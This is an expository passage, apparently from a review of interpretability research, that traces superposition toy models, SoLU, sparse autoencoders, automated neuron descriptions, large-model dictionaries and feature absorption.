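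The ReLU is essential because without it, the two readings of −0.5 would count as errors even when only one feature is active. Elhage and colleagues show that a linear version of the model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions, so it keeps only the most important ones.

### Sudden changes between arrangements

Whether the triangle is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the three features is active with probability p, always with value 1, and all are equally important. The network could use the triangle, or it could give two features their own perpendicular directions and leave out the third. It could also give one feature its own direction and place the other two in opposite directions along the remaining axis, where they cancel if both are active. With b = 0, the expected squared errors are:

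| Chance that a feature is active | Leave one out: p | Opposite pair: 2p² | Triangle: 1.5p² + 1.5p³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| 40% | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| 60% | 0.600 | 0.720 | 0.864 |

The triangle is best for rare features, the opposite pair for more common ones, and leaving one out is best when features are active more than half the time. Each error changes smoothly with p, but the best arrangement switches abruptly where two of the errors cross. The best arrangement also depends on how important each feature is. If the third feature is only a tenth as important as the others, then when features are active 10% of the time the errors become 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, and leaving the third feature out is best.

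The trained networks behaved similarly. Some had two dimensions in which to store five features of varying importance. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. Networks trained at 80% sparsity stored four features as two opposite pairs, and those trained at 90% stored all five as a pentagon. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave networks one dimension for two features and varied both the sparsity and the second feature's importance. The networks ignored the second feature, used the dimension only for that feature, or stored both in opposite directions. The outcome changed abruptly as sparsity and importance varied, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change, by analogy with water freezing.

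They also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² ÷ Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. In the triangle, each feature gets 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 of a dimension. In an opposite pair, each gets 1/2. The measured values clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4 for features arranged as a tetrahedron and 2/5 for a pentagon. Similar shapes appear in a classic problem about points that repel each other on a sphere, and the mathematics of repulsion is similar to that of interference.

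Features that tended to occur together usually had perpendicular directions, so that they did not interfere, while features that never occurred together had opposite directions. This fits the proposed explanation of the car circuit, that cars and dogs share neurons because they rarely appear together.

Several outside researchers, including some at DeepMind and OpenAI, reproduced the basic results, so superposition does occur in small networks under these conditions. The results don't settle whether large networks use it, because the toy data were built on the hypothesis's own assumptions that there are many sparse features and that each is stored along a direction. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure about the geometry, which they thought might partly be an artifact of the toy model. A replication at Redwood Research, an AI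 safety organisation, found that the boundaries between regimes looked quite different with other activation functions.

Elhage and colleagues also found another possible source of adversarial examples in the toy networks. An attacker can slightly change many features that interfere with an important one, and the small errors add up. Vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Ilyas and colleagues had traced adversarial examples to patterns that really predict the label, whereas these attacks exploit interference between features packed together. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to guess how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

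### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers often use "polysemantic" and "superposition" interchangeably, but superposition is one possible explanation for the polysemantic neurons they observe. Each can occur without the other.

Suppose a layer with two neurons stores two features, "cat" and "car", along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron fires equally for cats and cars, so it is polysemantic. Because the directions are at right angles, a dot product with each one recovers its feature perfectly, even when both features are present. There is no superposition, since the layer has as many dimensions as features. Bau and colleagues had made their image classifiers less readable in the same way, by rotating a layer's activations without losing any information.

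The reverse case, superposition without polysemantic neurons, can occur in the residual stream of a transformer. The stream can hold more features than it has dimensions, but its individual entries have no special status, so they don't count as neurons. In a layer that does have neurons, superposition forces at least some of them to respond to more than one feature, though others can still respond to only one. Elhage and colleagues found both kinds in the same toy network after adding a ReLU to its middle layer, which turned that layer's entries into neurons.

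A neuron may also look polysemantic because it detects a single property that people do not recognise. Finding that a neuron fires for cats and cars is therefore not enough to show that the network is in superposition. The remedy also depends on the cause. A rotation would separate the two features in the two-neuron example, but no rotation can separate three features stored in a plane.

### Computing with overlapping features

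The toy network only stores features and recovers them. A real network must also compute new features from old ones, and it would gain less from superposition if it had to separate the features before computing with them. Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can compute with features still in superposition by training one to output the absolute value of each feature. If features don't share neurons, this takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They gave the network 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing.

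Each neuron responded to a single feature when features were common. When features were sparse enough, the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons, so it had learned to compute with overlapping features.

Some neurons did this with uneven weights. Suppose a neuron receives 2a − 0.5b from features a and b, and sends half its activation to the output for a and twice its activation to the output for b. If b is −1 and a is absent, the neuron's activation is 0.5. It correctly contributes 1 to the output for b and adds an error of only 0.25 to the output for a. If a is 1 and b is absent, the activation is 2. The output for a correctly receives 1, but the output for b receives 4 when it should be 0. A second neuron fires in this case and pushes the output for b below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to 0.

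Many neurons in these networks had one main feature with a large weight and several minor ones with small weights. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, while their weaker activations came from a mix of features. Someone who looked only at the top examples would conclude that such a neuron responds to a single feature.

Superposition also makes the weights harder to interpret. In the triangle, the network connects features 1 and 2 with an effective weight of −0.5 even though they have nothing to do with each other, an effect called interference. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained two toy networks from different random starting points and compared their weights. The useful connections were strongly positive in both, while the interference in one network was unrelated to the interference in the other. Ignoring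 small weights does not reliably remove the interference, because in a more realistic version the useful weights and the interference overlapped in size. Someone who had found all the right features could therefore still misread how they connect. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary.

### SoLU and the features it hid

Three months before the toy models appeared, the same group at Anthropic had tried to train language models with cleaner neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the nonlinear function in the MLP blocks with one they called SoLU:

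SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives the largest numbers by far the largest shares. Multiplying each entry by its share leaves a single large activation almost unchanged, so (4, 0, 0, 0) stays about the same. It shrinks a pattern spread over several neurons, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). This rewards a network for giving each feature its own neuron.

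SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation step, which rescales the activations to a standard size, restored their performance. The researchers then compared the resulting models with ordinary ones at five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers and about 50 billion weights. For each of 600 neurons, an evaluator spent one or two minutes reading passages that activated it strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

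In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. The researchers did not know why the gain shrank, though larger models may have subtler features that take longer than two minutes to recognise. Many of the neurons they found in SoLU models were specific. One responded to the word "die" in German, another to "die" in Dutch and a third to "die" in Afrikaans, while a fourth responded to numbers only when they counted people.

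The normalisation step preserved the gain in interpretable neurons, but it may also have reintroduced some superposition. When activation is spread across many neurons, SoLU shrinks the whole activation vector, and normalisation then enlarges it again. Features that don't line up with individual neurons can therefore pass through as small activations that an observer would probably ignore. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after normalisation than before it. The check was informal and unblinded, but it suggests that SoLU had hidden some features rather than separated them.

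Elhage and colleagues also later lost confidence in their measure. They had hoped that a neuron with clean strong activations would usually be clean at weaker activations too, but further experiments made this seem less likely, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations. They had also regarded the recovery in performance after adding normalisation as moderate evidence for superposition, because normalisation let features overlap again. This evidence is indirect because normalisation can also make training easier, which is why they originally added it.

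### Looking beyond neurons

If superposition is common, capturing every feature takes more directions than there are neurons. Elhage and colleagues saw two ways forward, which researchers could also combine. One was to train networks without superposition, but SoLU had shown how hard this was to do without losing performance or hiding features. The other was to take an ordinary trained network and search its activations for more directions than it has neurons, assuming that only a few are active at once. This second approach doesn't affect the network's performance, and mathematicians already had methods for such searches, known as sparse coding or dictionary learning.

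*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that a search of this kind split some of the model's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features and found curve detectors for orientations that the known neurons did not cover.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, recall that neurons in language models fired on many unrelated inputs, that representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and that single facts appeared to be spread over many neurons. According to Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, much of the field turned to learned sets of features because researchers thought neurons were too polysemantic to study directly.

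## 2023 to 2024: sparse autoencoders

Neuroscientists had worked on a similar search in the 1990s. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why many cells in the first visual area of a mammal's brain respond to short edges at one place and angle. They guessed that natural images have a sparse structure, so that a few elements from a large set are enough to describe any one image. They wrote each image patch I as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ with weights aᵢ, and looked for the patterns that gave the lowest total cost:

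E = |I − Σ aᵢφᵢ|² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes representing a patch with many patterns, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Olshausen and Field tried several functions for S, including the absolute value |aᵢ|, and got similar results. The algorithm repeatedly finds the best weights for each patch while holding the patterns fixed, then adjusts the patterns slightly to lower the average sum of the two terms.

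They ran the algorithm on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. Most of the 192 patterns turned into short edges or stripes with their own position, angle and width, much like the patterns that the brain cells respond to most strongly. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, had given patterns that covered the whole patch. On artificial images made from known sparse components, the algorithm recovered the components even when they were not perpendicular. It also allowed more patterns than the data had dimensions, a case that *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) examined.

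If a language model stores features in superposition, each of its activation vectors is a sum of a few directions from a set larger than the number of dimensions, and the directions in that set overlap slightly. After the toy models of 2022, several groups began to look for these directions with sparse autoencoders.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder replaces the slow search for weights with a small network that computes them in one step. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a long list f of latent activations, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the vector. The version in Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), *Towards Monosemanticity*, amounts to:

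f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

L = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Column i of D is the direction of latent i and always has length 1. Training lowers the average of L over many activation vectors. The last term is called the L1 penalty because it adds up the latent activations, which equal their absolute values since they are never negative.

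The three directions in a plane from the toy model of superposition illustrate the effect of the L1 penalty. They were (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which add up to zero. The activation vector (1, 0) can therefore be written as 1 times the first direction, or as 2 times the first plus 1 times each of the others. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is sparser. If the directions did not have a fixed length, the autoencoder could lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by halving every activation and doubling every direction.

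In practice, training goes as follows:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activation vectors at one place, such as the residual stream after a certain layer.
2. Pass a batch of these vectors through the encoder and decoder and compute L.
3. Adjust E, D, b and c slightly to lower L, keeping the directions at length 1. The language model's own weights do not change.
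4. Repeat with new vectors, and from time to time restart any latents that have stopped firing.

The last step deals with dead latents, which waste space in the dictionary (the usual name for the whole set of directions). Bricken and colleagues restarted each dead latent by pointing it at an activation vector that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. They also found that more data made the latents sharper, and ended up training on 8 billion activation vectors. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents.

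Researchers also have to decide whether the encoder and decoder should use the same direction for each latent. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which halves the memory needed. Bricken and colleagues allowed the directions to differ. When two latents have similar decoder directions, their encoder vectors can then point further apart, which helps the encoder distinguish them. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another small model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors, where 1 would mean that they point the same way.

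Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms for sparse coding but preferred the autoencoder, partly because it could handle billions of vectors. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover information that the language model could not access. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP block, so the next layer can probably extract whatever information the autoencoder can.

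By then, the same group had given up on training language models whose neurons each respond to a single feature. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues saw the same thing in real models that they had trained to have only one neuron active at a time. An autoencoder avoids this particular incentive because it minimises squared error instead of predicting tokens.

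### Descriptions written by a language model

A dictionary with thousands of latents is too long for people to read through. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), published a few months before the first dictionaries, offered a way to automate the work. It used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. The method gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A language model then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages from the description alone, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

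Most neurons scored badly. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives an average of 0.147 for the tenth layer. OpenAI's team also searched the same layer for directions that GPT-4 could describe well, and these averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. These high scores are less impressive than they look because the search optimised the score directly, but they did suggest that neurons were not the best units to describe.

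Even a high score was weak evidence that a description was accurate. About 1,700 neurons, 0.6% of the total, scored at least 0.8, and Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of them in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They wrote new sentences containing things that each description covered, and collected other sentences on which the neuron fired. The neurons fired on only 64% of the things their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the things on which the neurons fired. One neuron described as responding to days of the week did not fire on "Thursday" in one sentence and fired on part of "Philadelphia" in another. Among these 300 neurons, higher scores did not go with more accurate descriptions.

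This can happen because the scoring procedure used ten passages per neuron, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong. But if "2001" appears in one passage in a thousand, the chance that any of the five random passages contains it is about 0.5%, so the mistake will almost never lower the score.

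Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons did what their descriptions implied. For a neuron described as responding to years, they gave the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replaced the neuron's activation with its value for a different year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions. Some descriptions could still be right, since a neuron may be one of many that carry a concept, but editing that neuron alone would not have the effect its description suggests.

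Bills and colleagues had proposed a causal score of their own. They replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones, measured how much the model's output changed, and compared this with the change from using the neuron's average activation instead. This took too much computation for routine use, and they judged correlation a reasonable substitute.

Later methods tested descriptions on text or images created for the test, which is closer to what Huang and colleagues recommended. In SASC, as Atkinson and Feucht describe it, a language model writes text that fits the description, and the score is how much more strongly the unit responds to this text than to unrelated text. SASC correctly described 88% of artificial units whose meaning the researchers knew. MAIA, a system for image networks, lets a language model generate or edit images, see how the unit responds, and revise its description.

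All of these describe a unit by its inputs. Researchers can also describe it by its effects, such as the tokens its direction makes more likely. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that such descriptions have shown more promise for controlling what a model writes.

### First results on small language models

Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. Each run used 5 to 50 million activation vectors and took less than an hour on one GPU. They scored the latents for interpretability with the method of Bills and colleagues and compared them with directions from other methods, including PCA and independent component analysis, and with random directions. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the latents scored far higher than the alternatives. By layer 4 they were about level with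 independent component analysis, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Scores also varied widely within a dictionary, and the first five latents of one scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

They then tested whether the latents affected the model's predictions. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". The researchers also ran the model with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and copied latent activations from that run into the original one until its predictions matched those of the "Vanessa" run. They needed to copy fewer latents than PCA directions to get equally close. One latent fired on certain apostrophes, and ablating it mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next, as one would expect if the model uses it to complete words like "let's".

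The reconstructions were not accurate enough to substitute for the real activations. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's output, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so the model became much worse at predicting text. They also varied λ and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. The curve had no sharp bend that might have marked a natural number of active latents, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct decomposition.

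Bricken and colleagues chose an even simpler model, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, and studied it in much more depth. They concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One of these fired on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. At high activations the share was 98%, and at the lowest it was 25%. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When they held the latent at its maximum, the model continued the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" with Arabic script instead of more numbers.

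No neuron matched the Arabic latent. The most similar one responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounted for only a small part of its activity. When the researchers trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, its dictionary contained a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original Arabic latent. They chose Arabic, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) as examples because a simple program can check when each is present, which makes these latents easier to verify than most.

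To assess typical latents, one of the researchers rated a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater scored each one out of 14, based on their confidence in an interpretation, how well the activations and the effects on the output fitted it, and how specific it was. Unlike the earlier tests on SoLU models, this one divided each unit's activation range into equal intervals so that the rater could judge weak and strong activations separately.

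Across 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even form a hypothesis about it, while the median latent interval scored 12. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the only rater was also an author, and weak activations fitted the interpretations less well than strong ones.

Latents also did better than neurons in an automated test. Anthropic's model Claude was given a description of a unit and had to predict which tokens the unit would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The autoencoder is trained without information about how the language model uses the activations, so any match between a latent's description and its effects must come from the language model.

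Bricken and colleagues also trained a dictionary on a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights. When Claude predicted the latents' activations, the median score was higher for this dictionary than for the one trained on the original transformer, because many of its latents fired on just one token. Heap and colleagues later found the same problem in larger models. Human raters, however, favoured the latents from the original transformer, and predictions of how latents affect the output were no better than chance for the shuffled model. Scores based only on when a latent fires are therefore a poor test of whether the model learned it.

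### How much a dictionary captures

Bricken and colleagues measured how much of the layer their dictionary explained by comparing the model's loss with the layer's original activations, with those activations set to zero, and with the autoencoder's reconstructions in their place. If the loss were 3.0 with the original activations, 4.0 with zeros and 3.21 with reconstructions, the dictionary would recover 79% of what the layer contributes. Their dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79%, and their largest recovered 94.5%.

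They warned that these percentages probably overstate how good the reconstructions are. Setting a whole layer to zero damages the model so much that even a mediocre reconstruction looks good by comparison. The last few per cent may also depend on a very large number of rare features.

Besides adding new latents, larger dictionaries divided some of the old ones into several more specific latents. Base64 had one latent in the dictionary of 512, three in the dictionary of 4,096, and many more in the dictionary of 16,384. One large dictionary had over a hundred latents that mainly responded to "the", each in a different kind of text. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. They conjectured that there is some ideal set of features, grouped in tight clusters of similar ones, and that a small dictionary summarizes each cluster. If so, the exact size of the dictionary matters less than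 it might seem.

Bricken and colleagues also considered that the L1 penalty might have created the combined features. A model could represent "the" and "physics" separately and combine them when both are present. Even then, the penalty might produce a single latent for "the in physics", because one latent is sparser than two. Their experiments did not settle the question, but they thought that the combined features were at least partly real, because a model that only adds up the effects of "the" and "physics" cannot make predictions as sharp as one with a feature for the combination.

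### Shrinkage and how to avoid it

The L1 penalty has a side effect. It is meant to switch off latents that are not needed, but it also lowers the activations of those that are. Suppose a latent's direction is exactly right and its true activation is a. If the autoencoder reports f instead, the cost is:

(a − f)² + λf

This loss is lowest at f = a − λ/2, which is below the correct value, a. With a = 5 and λ = 0.4, the correct value gives a loss of 0 + 2 = 2, while 4.8 gives 0.04 + 1.92 = 1.96. The same happens to every active latent, so the reconstruction comes out too small. Researchers call this shrinkage. Lowering λ reduces it but leaves more latents active.

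Several designs from 2024 separate whether a latent is active from how active it is. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Because k fixes the number of active latents, training can minimise the reconstruction error without a sparsity penalty. Researchers at Google DeepMind used JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

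Suppose the encoder computes 3.0, 2.1, 0.4 and 0.2 for four latents before the last step, and only the first two belong in the reconstruction:

| Design | Output | What keeps it sparse |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a constant of −0.5 | 2.5, 1.6, 0, 0 | A penalty on the sum of the activations |
| TopK with k = 2 | 3.0, 2.1, 0, 0 | A fixed number of active latents |
| JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 | 3.0, 2.1, 0, 0 | A penalty on the number of active latents |

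An ordinary ReLU can remove the two small values only by subtracting something from all four. The other designs leave the large values alone.

JumpReLU is harder to train. The number of active latents changes in whole steps, so a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't affect it, and the gradient is usually zero. The DeepMind team used an approximate gradient based on activations close to the threshold. TopK's drawback is that it uses the same number of latents for every token, whether the text is simple or complicated. A variant called BatchTopK sets only the average number per token across a batch.

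By early 2025, Shu and colleagues had listed 13 variants of the basic design. Most aimed for a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. That trade-off is easy to measure, but a better one does not show whether the latents are easier to understand or closer to what the model uses.

### Dictionaries for Claude, GPT-4 and Gemma

Bricken and colleagues had estimated that a dictionary 100 times as large as an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons would need about 20 billion weights. They said that training dictionaries for large models might cost more than training the models, but they were hopeful because AI companies are good at this kind of engineering problem.

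In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. To choose the settings, they first measured how the loss changed with dictionary size and the amount of training. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

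Many of the latents were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others fired on errors in code, sycophantic praise, deception and descriptions of dangerous weapons.

To steer the model, the researchers split the activation vector x into the reconstruction x̂ and the error e, so that x = x̂ + e. They set one latent in the reconstruction to a chosen value, then added the error back to preserve what the dictionary had missed. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude claimed to be the bridge. Anthropic put a version of this model online for a day as "Golden Gate Claude", and it brought up the bridge in answers to many kinds of questions.

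The demonstration showed that the latent affects what the model writes, and that its effect matches its description. But the latent was set to ten times its normal maximum, far outside its usual range, so the result is weaker evidence of what it does in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues were also cautious about interpreting safety-related latents. A latent for lying does not show that the model lies, because any model trained on text about lying will have some representation of it.

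The dictionaries were incomplete as well. About 65% of the latents in the largest one were dead. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. They concluded that finding a full set of features for all layers would take much more computing power than training the model did, at least with their methods.

A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described a TopK autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4 activations for 40 billion tokens. Fewer of its latents were dead, only 7%, because they started the encoder's vectors in the same directions as the decoder's and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

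Gao and colleagues also measured the quality of the reconstruction by the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text equally well. This is more informative than the older measure, which compares the reconstruction with setting the activations to zero and can be close to 100% even when the model's ability falls substantially. Their autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss by the older measure, but GPT-4 with the reconstructed activations predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

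OpenAI also measured the quality of its dictionaries in several other ways. One test checked whether a dictionary had latents for expected properties, such as the language of a text or the topic of a news story, by measuring how well the best single latent could predict each property. Larger dictionaries generally did better on these measures. But OpenAI said that many latents were hard to interpret and that some fired for no clear reason. The autoencoder had also seen only passages of 64 tokens, which may be too short to show GPT-4's more interesting behaviour. OpenAI thought a complete map of such a model might need billions or trillions of latents.

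Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gave outside researchers, who could not run experiments on the internals of Claude or GPT-4, a free collection of more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders for the open models Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B. The collection covered every layer of the two smaller models, including the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, and a few layers of the largest. Each autoencoder had between about 16,000 and 1 million latents, for a total of over 30 million. Training them took about 15% as much computing power as training Gemma 2 9B.

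The DeepMind team's collection offered several levels of sparsity at each place in the model, so they reported reconstruction quality as a plot rather than a single figure. The plot showed the number of active latents against the increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. Errors in the residual stream did more damage than errors in the output of one block, because later layers receive all their input through the residual stream. The team hoped others would use the collection to answer questions such as whether sparse autoencoders find the model's true concepts.

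### What researchers believed at the end of 2024

By the end of 2024, sparse autoencoders were the leading method for finding features in language models. Barez and colleagues date feature extraction from models with billions of weights to mid-2024, and Shu and colleagues called the method particularly promising a few months later. Researchers generally accepted that latents were easier to interpret than neurons and that steering with them could change a model's behaviour predictably. Many also expected larger dictionaries and better designs to reduce reconstruction error, so that progress would depend largely on engineering and computing power.

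Some doubted that scale was the main obstacle. In notes for a university class that December, Atkinson and Feucht argued that the hard problems were conceptual, since nobody knew which units to interpret or what form an explanation should take. There was also little evidence on whether a dictionary helped with practical tasks more than simpler tools such as linear probes. Researchers began comparing the two systematically over the following year, and the results disappointed many of them.

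## 2024 to 2025: what tests of sparse autoencoders found

If a latent stands for "starts with S", it should fire on every token that starts with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, using a task with easily established answers. They trained 26 linear probes, one for each first letter, then searched each Gemma Scope dictionary for the latents closest to them.

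No dictionary did as well as the probes. One dictionary had a latent that looked like a good detector of tokens beginning with S. It fired on most of them, but not on "short". A different latent, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, fired instead.

The model still encoded the fact that "short" starts with S. When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" latent, the model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. When they first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the S probe, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent had taken over the first-letter information, which they call feature absorption.

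### Why general latents fall silent

The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. On "short", the activation vector is s + w, and a dictionary can reconstruct it perfectly in two ways:

| Dictionary | What fires on "short" | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for s and w | s at 1 and w at 1 | 2 |
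| A merged latent, (s + w) ÷ √2 | The merged latent at 1.41 | 1.41 |

The merged latent represents "short" with fewer active latents, so training favours it. The "starts with S" latent then must not fire on "short", because that would add s a second time. It can still fire on other words as before.

Chanin and colleagues proved a similar result for directions whose length can vary, where the penalty on "short" falls from 2 to 1. Write p for the probability that both features are present, q for the probability that only the general one is, and δ for the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The average penalty is:

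p(2 − δ) + q

Reconstruction stays perfect for every δ, so more absorption always lowers the loss, however rare the specific feature is. Absorption can also occur when the features do not form a strict hierarchy. In a toy model where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

The researchers found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they had trained on two other language models. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, so scaling up does not fix it. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place. First letters are a narrow test, but training encourages absorption wherever one feature implies another. A latent for deception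 could fail to activate on one particular kind of deception, and the examples that activate it most strongly would not reveal the gap.

Feature splitting is easier to handle than absorption. One dictionary had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l, and a researcher who wants both can combine them. With absorption, a latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover, and latents whose names suggest something else activate instead. It is hard to predict which inputs will be missed.

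The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, described by Bussmann and colleagues in 2025, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. Training requires the first few thousand latents to reconstruct the activation vector by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. It minimizes the sum of these groups' errors. Suppose the smallest group contains a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short". On the word "short", the group's squared error is 1 if the S latent fires, since only w is missing, and 2 if it doesn't, so not firing now adds to the total error.

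SAEBench, a set of eight tests that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, showed that Matryoshka dictionaries were slightly worse on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction but much better at separating concepts. Researchers who tuned for those measures could therefore miss the better design. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, wrote in March 2025 that the Matryoshka method, a fairly small change to the loss, seemed to have made substantial progress on absorption.

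### Different dictionaries from one model

Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a model has some ideal set of features, which dictionaries of different sizes summarise more or less finely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) proposed that such a set would have to be unique and complete, and that its features would have to be atomic, meaning that none breaks down into simpler ones. They tested for completeness and atomicity.

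"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by adding latents from a larger one and measuring the reconstruction error. The error falls when a latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, and rises when the latent duplicates information already there, in which case it should replace its counterparts instead of joining them. Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary. In GPT-2 Small, latents that scored below 0.7 tended to reduce the error.

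Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. Some latents in the larger dictionaries captured features that the smaller ones missed entirely, while others captured finer detail in features the smaller ones already represented.

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, which feature splitting does not explain. Bricken and colleagues had suspected that the sparsity penalty favours latents that combine several features. For example, a large dictionary might have a separate latent for each of the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes. A "blue square" latent would then not show that the model represents colour and shape separately.

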